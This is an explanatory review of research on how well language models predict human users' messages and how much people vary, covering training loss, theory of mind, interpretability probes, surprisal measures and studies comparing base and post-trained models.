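# Whether language models can model other agents' unpredictability and track where their predictions fail

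## Predicting text and predicting people

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. People wrote much of the text used to build these models, and a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude reads new human text whenever its user types a message. The model is therefore a predictor of people in form, and people often do things that nobody predicted. Whether it can take account of that depends partly on whether its forecasts leave room for how much people differ, and partly on whether anything inside the model changes when a forecast about a person fails. A harder question is whether such failures could help the model represent the person as a separate agent with their own beliefs and wishes.

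### From text predictor to chat model

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and score its forecast at every position. The score, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came (the token's surprisal). The documentation of Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool, gives the loss for a text of T tokens as

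L = − Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p is the probability of the token at position t, given everything before it. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the loss down.

The loss never reaches zero because most texts could continue in many ways, and the best a model can do is assign each continuation the right probability. As Asvin and Lindsey point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a model's predictions during pretraining also have no effect on the text that follows.

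This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given the prompt "The capital of the United States is" keeps writing until it reaches its length limit or produces an end marker. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on example conversations and then usually reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 45 billion of post-training, less than 1% as much. Most of what such a model has learned about how people write therefore presumably comes from pretraining.

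A chat is still a single text. A chat template wraps each message in special marker tokens, which show whether the words belong to the user, the assistant or the system message (the operator's standing instructions). To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn and lets the model continue. It could also add the marker that opens a user turn. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open post-trained models only that user marker. The models wrote the kinds of questions users ask, many of them very close to items in their post-training data.

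### Whose words count in training

In post-training, developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens. The user's words are still part of the input, and training still shapes how the model reads them because a good answer depends on them, but the model isn't penalised for predicting them badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for excluding the prompt: computing loss on it wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them.

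Recipes published in 2026 mostly follow this rule. *Motif 3* (2026) counts only predictions of tokens in assistant responses, as does the fine-tuning in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower version for a model that reasons before it answers, in which only the final assistant turn contributes to the loss. For agents that use software tools, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends training on the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answers, but never on tool results or user messages. These recipes are open, and the companies with the strongest closed models seldom publish theirs. The rule is not automatic either, since developers using Hugging Face's tool have to turn on assistant-only loss for chat data.

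Models can also be trained on the user's side of conversations in other ways. Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly include chat-like data in earlier stages of training, and *Safety Mid-Training* contrasts its fine-tuning, which trains only on the assistant's text, with a mid-training stage that has no such restriction. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a model that fills in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, as most models do. Its fine-tuning blanks out tokens in the prompt as well as the response.

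The clearest exception is *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), which makes the user's reply an explicit training target. It trained an assistant to draft an answer, predict how the user would respond, and revise the draft until it predicted that the user would be satisfied. The loss included the surprisal of the user's reply to each draft. On a collaborative mathematics task, final accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But another language model played the users, so the assistant learned to predict a model's replies rather than a person's. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used about 14,000 conversations with real people, but did not train the model to predict the users' messages. Instead, it compared how probable the assistant's original words were with and without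 the user's next message in context. If a user had asked for only a yes or no and then complained about getting a full sentence, the extra words became less probable.

Developers have relaxed the rule further for machines than for people. In *ECHO* (2026), agents that work in a computer terminal also learn to predict the terminal's output. The prediction term has to stay small, because too much weight on it could make training collapse into behaviour with predictable but useless results. Better performance after such training is also weak evidence that an agent has learned to predict anything. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) found that random rewards, which carried no information about the environment, widened the range of tasks that agents could solve. Zeng and colleagues partly address this worry, since they checked the predictions directly and found them more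 accurate after training.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested how well ordinary assistant models can still write as the user. They had 11 open models answer a question and then continue after the marker for a user's turn. When the models always chose their most probable token, hardly any reacted to the answer as a user might. The Qwen3.5 models mostly copied the original question, while the gpt-oss models kept writing as the assistant. This fits with what Barbero and colleagues saw, since a post-trained model can produce a user's opening question and still be poor at producing a user's reaction.

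But the most probable continuation is only one of many a model could produce. When Shekkizhar and colleagues sampled at random from the model's probabilities, one Qwen model's rate of genuine follow-ups on grade-school mathematics problems rose from zero to 22%. They also fine-tuned a small model on longer collaborative conversations, still computing the loss only on assistant turns. Its rate on two other benchmarks rose from 1–2% to 46–48%, though its accuracy in mathematics fell sharply. Assistant-only loss evidently does not stop a model from learning how users react. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton denies that chat models predict the user at all, and the training rule alone cannot settle whether he is right. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that their test measures what a model writes, and that a model could encode more about the conversation than it expresses.

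### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use those states to predict their behavior. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff brought the term into use in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. The word "theory" fits because we can't observe other people's beliefs directly and have to infer them from what they say and do.

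The standard test is the false-belief task. Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves them to a coat pocket. Where will Anna look when she comes back? The right answer is the drawer, because she still believes the keys are there. Someone who tracks only where the keys are will say the coat pocket. If Ben had left the keys alone, both ways of reasoning would lead to "the drawer", and the tester couldn't tell which one someone had used.

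### Looking inside a model

A correct answer about Anna's keys is evidence about the model's behaviour. To find out what produced the answer, researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a token. They train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict a property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable from the activations.

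A model might not use information that can be decoded from its activations, so researchers test this by changing the activations. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes to match the first run. In steering, they push the activations in a chosen direction and see whether the model's behaviour shifts accordingly.

Asvin and Lindsey used probes to read a model's activations and also intervened on them. They had the model name a food of its choice and then judge whether someone else had planted the beginning of its answer. When they replaced its stored activations for the user's prompt with those from a prompt about haggis, the model wrongly reported that the opening had been planted. They also found activations that tracked how improbable the latest token had been, and steering along these changed how spread out the model's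 next forecast was. Activations that tracked the spread of the forecast itself were just as easy to read, but steering along them had only a marginal effect, a difference that probing alone would not have shown.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for truthfulness. It splits a true/false probe into finer components and switches off groups of them. A component's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to whether it drove the model's behaviour. Switching off components chosen for both alignment and activity changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as switching off those chosen for alignment alone, but still in only 17.6% of cases. *Representation Without Control* (2026) accordingly treats readout and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

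A probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) holds that decodability is necessary, though not sufficient, for a causal role, but a result from a vision model that counts objects suggests that "necessary" is too strong. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), patching some of that model's middle-layer activations changed its count even though linear probes could barely read the count from them. The final layer had activations that were easy to read but had no influence on the count.

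### An unexpected reply

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy up a report. The assistant offers to add a short summary at the end, and the user replies, "There's one already," but the report has no summary. In this case, three different claims about the language model are easy to confuse.

One claim is that the model predicted that people would vary. Suppose that of 100 users who get this offer, 70 accept, 20 decline and 10 write something else, such as a joke, a new request or a mistake like this one. A model that had put 70%, 20% and 10% on those outcomes predicted about the right amount of variety, while one that had put 98% on acceptance predicted too little. This claim is about the probabilities before the reply arrives. Checking it takes many users, because one odd reply is compatible with either forecast.

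Another claim is that something in the model registered the reply as unlikely. This requires an internal state that tracks the improbability and affects what the model does next. A researcher can always calculate afterwards how improbable the model had made those words, but that calculation doesn't show that the model has such a state.

The last possibility is that the model attributes the reply to someone with beliefs of their own. It then represents both the user's belief that the report has a summary and the fact that it has none. From this it can predict that a new summary will puzzle the user, or infer that the user may have an older draft open.

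Each of these can be true while the others are false. A table of past replies and their frequencies would forecast the variety perfectly, but it would not change when a rare reply came in. A model that is far too confident that a reply will be yes can have a strong internal signal of surprise, and there will be more occasions for that signal than in a better forecaster. The signal also need not involve people. Asvin and Lindsey found one in a base model processing ordinary web text, where a misprint, like a rare reply, is improbable.

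A model can attribute beliefs to someone without first making a failed prediction. If the user had simply said yes, the model could still have represented them as thinking that the report lacked a summary. It could also attribute the same beliefs to every user, in which case it would have a detailed picture of one standard person but allow for almost no variation between users.

The assistant's next message will not show which of these cases is true. If the assistant suggests that the user may be looking at an older draft, it may have worked out what the user believes, or it may be repeating a stock phrase from customer support. If it agrees that there is already a summary, it may have taken the user's words as a fact about the report, or it may have correctly represented the user's mistaken belief and deferred to the user anyway.

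That is why the working definition of a representation of another mind refers to what is inside the model. Such a representation is an internal state that carries information about what an agent believes or wants, is separate from the model's representation of the facts, and is used by the model to predict that agent. The definition does not require consciousness. A probe can provide evidence that the state carries the information, and cases of false belief can provide evidence that it is separate from the facts, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it to predict the agent.

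The definition is close to what philosophers require of representations in general. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), mainstream theories hold that a pattern of activations must meet three criteria to count as representing something. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), drawing on the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, matches each criterion with a kind of experiment. A successful probe is evidence that the pattern carries the information. If performance drops when researchers erase the information, the model was using it. If performance improves when they push the pattern towards the correct value, the pattern had been misrepresenting something, so it is capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this last criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

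The possibility of error is harder to give up when a model represents other minds. The user can be wrong about the report, and the model can be wrong about the user, who may have been joking when they wrote that there was already a summary. The model can account for the user's error by representing the user's beliefs separately from the facts. A failed prediction might expose the model's own error, but if the model's state could not be wrong about the user, there would be nothing to correct.

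## Measuring how badly a model predicts human messages

A model can predict well and still give a low probability to the reply a user sends. If one user in ten turns down an offer, for example, even a perfect predictor gives a refusal a probability of 0.1. Measuring how badly a model predicts people therefore means separating the unpredictability that no predictor could remove from the model's own mistakes.

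### Surprisal, entropy and excess surprise

Write q(x) for the probability that a model gives to token x as the next one. The token's surprisal, which the training loss adds up, is then

s(x) = −log q(x).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter has 2. (With natural logarithms, as in the training loss, 1 bit becomes 0.69.)

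Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects before it sees the token, averaged over its own forecast:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x), summed over every token x in the vocabulary.

A token's surprisal, s(x), can differ from the entropy of the model's prediction, H(q), at any position in a text. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) computes both for each token. Excess surprise is the difference, s(x) − H(q). It is positive when the token is more surprising than expected under the model's predicted distribution.

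Now let p(x) be the true probability that people in this situation write x. The model's average surprisal over many people is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

H(p) is the entropy of what people do. This uncertainty is irreducible because it would remain even for a perfect predictor with the same information. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures model error. It is never negative and is zero only when q matches p. Training can't change what people do, so it can lower the cross-entropy only by lowering the divergence, as Kang, Wright and colleagues note in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026).

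Most papers report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the model did as badly as if it had been choosing among 8 equally likely tokens each time.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant asks users whether they want a summary, and 60% say yes, 30% say no, and 10% write something else. A model assigns far too high a probability to yes. For simplicity, each reply counts as one token.

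| Reply | True probability | Model's probability | Surprisal (bits) | Excess surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.04 | 4.64 | 4.32 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 6.32 |
| Average over users | | | 2.10 | 1.78 |

The model's predictions have an entropy of 0.32 bits, which is what the average surprise would be if people's answers followed those predictions. The actual average is 2.10 bits. Of this, 1.30 bits are irreducible because people's answers vary, and the other 0.81 are model error (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). In terms of perplexity, the predictions imply 1.25, the actual value is 4.3, and the lowest achievable value is about 2.5.

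These are averages, so even the perfect predictor can do worse on a single reply. Its surprisal is 3.32 bits whenever a user writes something else.

Average excess surprise also differs from model error. Here it is 1.78 bits, the sum of 0.81 bits of model error and the 0.97 bits by which the model underestimated how varied the answers are. If a model gave each of the three replies a probability of one third, its expected and actual surprise would both be 1.58 bits. Its average excess surprise would be zero, but it would still have 0.29 bits of model error because it gives yes, the most common answer, the same probability as the others. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) requires an accurate model's expected and actual surprise to match, but a model can meet this requirement, as this one does, and still be wrong about people.

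Nobody knows p for real messages, because a user writes only one reply to a given conversation, so researchers can't count how often that user would write each possible reply. The average surprisal of a good model gives only an upper bound on the true entropy, and the bound tightens as the model improves, as Cao, Valiant and Liang explain in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025). Researchers can still compare two models if both read the same messages, with the same context and the same division into tokens. The irreducible part of the surprisal is then the same for both, so any difference in their average surprisal is a difference in model error.

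### Training a model to write as the user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained two Llama base models on users' messages, which post-training usually leaves out of the loss. The messages came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. After removing near-duplicates (one prompt template alone appeared in 81,196 conversations), they had about 344,000 conversations for training. No user appeared in both the training and the test data. They named the models UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, after their sizes in billions of weights.

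Naous and colleagues also gave the models a short statement of what the user wanted, called the intent. GPT-4o wrote it after reading the whole conversation, with instructions to leave out the details. The comparison models included USP-8b, an earlier model trained to simulate users, and ordinary assistants told to play a user, make occasional typos and avoid wordiness. They measured perplexity on the user's messages in unseen WildChat conversations and in PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations.

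| Model | WildChat, no intent | PRISM, no intent | WildChat, intent given | PRISM, intent given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b-Base | 37.68 | 84.00 | 29.09 | 53.54 |
| Llama3-8b-Base | 98.29 | 89.98 | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 26.08 | 35.02 | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 26.19 | 40.25 | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| USP-8b | 32.08 | 50.91 | 21.78 | 30.16 |
| UserLM-1b | 8.30 | 18.58 | 7.78 | 10.33 |
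| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 14.92 | 4.33 | 7.42 |

On WildChat without an intent, UserLM-8b has a perplexity of 5.60, about 2.2 bits per token better than either assistant model. The models are scored on the same messages, so nearly all of that gap is error in the assistant models that training on users' messages removed. UserLM-8b also does better on PRISM, so its advantage isn't just due to familiarity with WildChat.

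In the columns with an intent, the model has more information and the task is also easier. Someone who knows that a user wants holiday tips in Algeria faces less irreducible uncertainty about the next message than someone who doesn't. Both changes contribute to UserLM-8b's drop from 14.92 to 7.42 on PRISM. The intent also contains a little hindsight, because GPT-4o wrote it after reading the messages that the model had to predict.

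Naous and colleagues then used UserLM-8b to test GPT-4o as an assistant. UserLM-8b played a user who wanted help with one of 65 mathematics or programming tasks, with ten conversations per task. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. An independent detector of AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's imitations.

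Most of the fall in success came from mathematics, where the rate dropped from 85% to 46%, compared with a drop from 70% to 63% in programming. Assistants needed every piece of information in the mathematics problems to solve them, but UserLM-8b passed on only 76.5% of it, while GPT-4o passed on 97.1%. The fall is therefore weak evidence that assistants do much worse with real people than tests suggest. UserLM-8b also added requirements that weren't in the task in 44% of conversations. Microsoft lists this among the model's risks because an invented requirement can contradict the task.

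Some of the difficulty came from the set-up. Naous and colleagues stopped UserLM-8b from ending conversations and discarded any message of more than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem at once, which real users sometimes do. GPT-4o's success depends heavily on how the user behaves, but the experiment included no human users, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

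### Base models and their post-trained versions

In the table from Naous and colleagues, both base models predict users worse than the assistants made from them, which is puzzling because post-training usually gives no direct practice at predicting users. Kang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models on five collections of dialogue: Reddit threads, two sets of conversations with chatbots (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M), and two sets of conversations between people doing a task together (MultiWOZ, about booking and tourist information, and DialOp, about planning a trip).

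For each conversation, they measured the perplexity of a person's real message under the model. They also had the model write the message itself and measured the perplexity of that version under the same model. The logarithm of this second perplexity estimates the model's entropy over whole replies. It differs slightly from the entropy in the definition of excess surprise, because the model predicts what follows its own words instead of the person's. If perplexity is much higher on human messages than on the model's own, people are more surprising than the model predicts.

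In the table, the first number in each cell is the perplexity on human messages and the second is the perplexity on the model's own.

| Collection | Mistral-24B base | Mistral-24B post-trained | Qwen2.5-14B base | Qwen2.5-14B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10.7 / 17.2 | 13.4 / 10.4 | 12.9 / 16.5 | 32.2 / 2.8 |
| WildChat | 3.6 / 9.0 | 4.1 / 7.0 | 3.8 / 7.4 | 5.9 / 2.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.3 / 7.3 | 4.3 / 5.0 | 3.5 / 6.2 | 12.6 / 2.2 |
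| MultiWOZ | 4.9 / 5.8 | 5.1 / 3.7 | 5.1 / 6.3 | 20.1 / 1.7 |
| DialOp | 10.9 / 12.0 | 12.4 / 10.0 | 12.3 / 8.1 | 57.3 / 2.5 |

In the full results, the base model predicted human messages better than the post-trained one in all six pairs of models and on all five collections. The gap varies a lot. Post-training only slightly worsened Mistral-24B's predictions, while the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B's surprisal on Reddit was about 3.5 bits per token higher for people's messages than for its own writing. The most extreme case is the post-trained Qwen3-8B, with a perplexity of 195 on people's DialOp messages and 4.6 on its own. That model normally reasons before it answers, and human messages don't include such reasoning, which may partly explain its high perplexity on them.

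Base models tend to overestimate how surprising human messages will be, while post-trained models mostly underestimate it. In 26 of 30 cases, a base model found its own messages more surprising than people's, and the gap for Mistral-24B on WildChat is 1.3 bits per token. These results are more lopsided than Kang and colleagues suggest when they describe the base models as close to parity between the two scores.

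Cao and colleagues found mismatches in the same two directions in encyclopedia articles, stories and computer code. Base models' entropy rose as they wrote, because each odd token became part of the text they had to continue. Post-training lowered the entropy but raised the surprisal of human text, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Increasing size alone reduces the base models' mismatch slowly. For the articles and stories, the trend implies that a tenfold reduction would take about 10 billion times as much data.

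Kang and colleagues also compared whole messages using MAUVE. It turns each message into a list of numbers that reflects its content, sorts the human and model messages into the same clusters, and compares how many of each fall into each cluster. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. On Reddit and the two chatbot collections, five of the six base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The post-trained models ranged from 0.41 to 0.90.

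Base models' advantage was less consistent on the task dialogues, where they scored only 0.46 to 0.71. On MultiWOZ, both post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions. MAUVE also doesn't measure whether a message fits its conversation, so randomly shuffling a model's replies among the conversations wouldn't change the score. A model could therefore score high because its messages collectively resemble what people write, even if it misjudged every individual user.

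### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers used WildChat but reported very different perplexities for similar models. Llama3-8b-Base had a perplexity of 98.29 in the study by Naous and colleagues, while its close relative Llama-3.1-8B had 4.33 in the study by Kang and colleagues, which is about 4.5 bits per token better. A minor model update is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the Naous study, the 8-billion-weight base model also did far worse than the 1-billion-weight one, although larger base models normally predict text better.

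The prompt format is the most likely cause. Kang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript labeled "User:" and "Assistant:", as in many dialogues on the web, and had them continue after the last "User:". Naous and colleagues don't state how they prompted the base models, but their own user models use Llama's chat template, and Microsoft's page for UserLM-8b puts the intent in the template's system message.

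If the base models got that template too, Llama3-8b-Base would have had no learned information about what the special tokens that mark the speaker and the end of a turn mean. The weights for those tokens are all zero in the original release, according to the page for a repaired copy, *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*. Another repaired copy, *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds*, is meant to reduce "glossolalia", or babbling, when the model encounters them. The zero weights would explain why the larger base model did worse than the smaller one. They wouldn't by themselves explain why the smaller one also did worse than its post-trained version, although any base model has seen far less chat-template text than an assistant has.

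Opening messages add to the problem. Kang and colleagues took their Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M messages from later in the conversation, when the model had already seen the user's language, topic and style. Naous and colleagues also scored the opening message. If the model isn't given the user's intent, only the prompt comes before that message, so irreducible uncertainty is highest and a model that can't interpret the format has no other information to use. On PRISM, the gap between Naous and colleagues' user models and all the others was largest at the first turn, even when every model was given the intent.

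The lack of a stated intent explains a smaller part of the base models' disadvantage. Giving the intent to the 8-billion-weight models cut the disadvantage from 1.16 bits per token to 0.17 on PRISM, and from 1.91 to 1.17 on WildChat. For the 1-billion-weight models, the disadvantage grew on both collections. If the lack of a topic were the main cause, the intent should have helped all the base models catch up.

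Kang and colleagues' comparison is biased in the other direction. The post-trained models received the transcript inside a chat prompt, with an instruction to continue as the user, so they, unlike the base models, had to produce the user's words in the assistant's turn. Part of the difference in results could therefore come from the prompt, even though the models are matched. A fair test would score the same messages with the base and post-trained versions of a model in both formats, and neither paper reports one.

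Still, the balance of evidence favours the base models. When Naous and colleagues started training from the assistant version of the 8-billion-weight model, it reached a perplexity of 27.25 on PRISM. Starting from the base version gave 14.92 without the intent and 7.42 with it, so the base model was evidently the better starting point for learning to predict users. Its terrible score of 98.29 before training probably reflects how badly it handled the prompt more than what it had learned about people.

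### What a per-token average leaves out

Even in a perfectly fair comparison, perplexity treats every kind of surprise alike. Suppose a user declines the offer of a summary by writing "nah theres alredy one". The surprisal of that message includes the decision to decline, the choice of "nah" over "no", the missing apostrophe and the misspelling. If each message expresses one intention, the sum is exact:

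−log q(message) = −log q(intention) − log q(wording, given the intention).

In the worked example, a model that gives "no" a probability of 0.04 instead of the correct 0.3 adds 2.9 bits to the surprisal of every refusal. Spread over a message of 12 tokens, that is 0.24 bits per token, which raises the perplexity by only 18%. A serious misjudgment of what the user wants can therefore affect the score less than a typing error. The topic of an opening message may also add a lot of surprisal, just because the model had no way to predict that this user would ask about tax rather than poetry.

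Short messages and unusual words are a particular problem for perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used one model to score several continuations of a text. A repetitive continuation and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexities. A well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest, partly because a short sentence gives the model little context for an unexpected word. Users' messages are often short, and their unusual words may be the important ones.

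Perplexity also depends on how a model divides the message into tokens. Suppose two models both give a message a total surprisal of 12 bits, but one divides it into three tokens and the other into four. The first has a perplexity of 16 and the second 8, although both assign the message the same probability. So in Kang and colleagues' results, the base and post-trained columns can be compared within a model family, but the Mistral columns can't be compared with the Qwen columns.

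In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose the unit that suits their question, such as a word, and treat tokens as an implementation detail. They calculate the probability of a sequence of units by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that could express it. For example, "Hale cited Levy" would count as the same sequence of words whether it had one space or two between the words.

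Averaging over a whole message can also hide where the model went wrong. Mi and colleagues tried to use a model's probabilities for a sentence to predict whether the model would misread an idiom or metaphor in it. For several of the larger models, predictors that used simple averages over the sentence caught no errors on the hardest datasets. Predictors that also used peaks in surprisal and entropy did better on all five datasets. Misreading an idiom is a different failure from misjudging a person, but a user's intention can also depend on one or two words.

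Kang and colleagues found that a post-trained model can be much worse than its base version at predicting people's words but somewhat better at matching what their messages do. They labelled each user message in MultiWOZ by its function, such as giving information, making a request or thanking someone, and compared how often people and models did each. The post-trained Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 27.3 on people's messages, five times that of its base version. But the mix of things its simulated users did was closer to the human mix, at a distance of 0.107 compared with 0.168 for the base version (0 means identical). For Mistral-24B, the base version was slightly closer, so post-training doesn't always improve this match.

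Those labels give overall frequencies but don't show whether the model predicted what a particular user would do. Checking that would require the total probability the model assigns to all the ways of saying no at that point in the conversation. Nobody can list them all, but a researcher can sample many replies from the model, sort them by intention and compare the shares with what people in the same situation choose.

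## Whether models know how much people vary

Expected unpredictability is the spread that a forecast allows for before the answer is known, such as the predicted share of users who will turn down an offer. It is harder to check in chats than in surveys and psychology experiments, where many people answer the same question and researchers can count their answers.

### Where the spread comes from

Kang and colleagues treat a person's next message as a draw from a mixture of possible speakers. Let u be the message, c the conversation so far, and z the hidden state of the speaker, such as their emotions, beliefs and goals. Then

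p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The formula averages the probability of writing u over every speaker who could have produced the conversation so far, giving more weight to the speakers who fit it better. A short conversation fits many speakers, so the forecast should be broad. Even a description of the speaker leaves many traits unspecified. If a prompt mentions only a 40-year-old nurse, one run of the model may produce a smoker and the next a non-smoker. Kang and colleagues point out that this is not a model error, because the description fits both people.

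Answers also vary for reasons other than differences between speakers. The same person may answer differently on another day, so p(u | c, z) can be broad even when z is fixed. The text may also leave out a fact about the situation that would determine the answer. The formula has no separate symbol for such a fact, but z can include it along with everything else the model can't observe.

Suppose 60% of users accept an offer of a summary. Perhaps 60% of users like summaries and always accept, while the rest never do. Every user might instead accept 60% of the time, depending on their mood. Or users might accept whenever their report lacks a summary, which is true of 60% of reports. In each case, a model that hasn't seen the report should forecast 0.6 for a new user, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Nothing removes this uncertainty if users are inconsistent, but one earlier reply from the same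 user removes it if tastes differ, and reading the report removes it if the reports differ.

Researchers can measure inconsistency by asking people the same questions twice. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and used the interviews to build a simulation of each one. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. A score of 100% would mean predicting someone as well as their own earlier answers do, which is a fairer target than perfect accuracy.

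### Sampling a forecast and asking for one

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a forecast from a model, testing 50 models on 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers. For sampling, the prompt told the model that it was a participant, and the model answered each question ten times. The forecast was the share of its answers that went to each option. For a stated forecast, the prompt told the model to estimate how a group of people would respond, and the model answered once with the percentage who would choose each option.

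Answers sampled from the models varied much less than people's. GPT-5.2 recovered 72% of human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. In one experiment, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 2 of 11 people said yes, but Gemini, Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, because all the numbers are odd. The example shows how the models settled on one rule while people hedged between several, though Wu and colleagues picked it because the mismatch was severe.

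Gemini matched people's answers much more closely when it stated a forecast of their distribution than when Wu and colleagues sampled its own answers over ten runs. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, its median distance on text experiments was 0.11 for stated forecasts and 0.29 for sampling. Sampling did worse in 91% of text experiments, 88% of those with images and 78% of those with video. Ten runs give only a coarse picture of a distribution, so part of this gap would remain even if the model's answers varied exactly as people's do.

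Repeated runs of a model can vary less than answers from a group of people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate people's ability from 1 to 5 after reading sentences with "even" or "only". "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is good at it, while "even Mike can bake a cake" suggests the opposite. People's ratings of the "only" sentences averaged 4.31, while the model gave a 5 all 2,400 times.

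Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, didn't help. Brousse and Radpour tried values from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the answers hardly changed. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one rating 99.99% and another 0.01%, a temperature of 2 lowers the first rating only to about 99%. Raising the temperature can spread out the model's existing probabilities, but it adds no information about which other answers people give.

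In the mixture formula, each new participant brings a new z. An assistant that always answers in the same voice keeps z nearly fixed, so its runs resemble one person answering the same question repeatedly, with a little noise. More variation between runs doesn't necessarily make the answers more human. In another of the experiments that Wu and colleagues collected, pirates walk past a treasure map without picking it up, and participants judge how likely it is that the pirates already know where the treasure is. People's average was 82 out of 100. Gemini interpreted the scene correctly in some runs and answered 80–85, but answered 20–30 in others. This wide spread comes from the model's changing answers about a scene on which people's average was clear.

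### How post-training narrows the spread

Kang and colleagues argue that pretraining on text by many people teaches a model the whole mixture of their voices, while post-training rewards a single consistent voice. After post-training, the speaker's personality hardly depends on the conversation.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, explain the narrowing by what each stage of training penalises or rewards. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that people do write, so the model has to cover every common answer. Training on human preferences rewards answers that raters like, and a model can earn that reward with just one of them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A model that always writes A pleases 60% of them, while one that copies their split pleases only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Developers usually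 add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the narrowing but doesn't remove the incentive.

To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks, and tested how well 45 models predicted the share of people who chose each option. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. In the earlier example, where 60% of users say yes, 30% say no and 10% say something else, the model that predicted 95%, 4% and 1% would score about −31 on a simple version of this measure. It correctly predicts that yes is the most common answer, but an even split would be closer to the true shares. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

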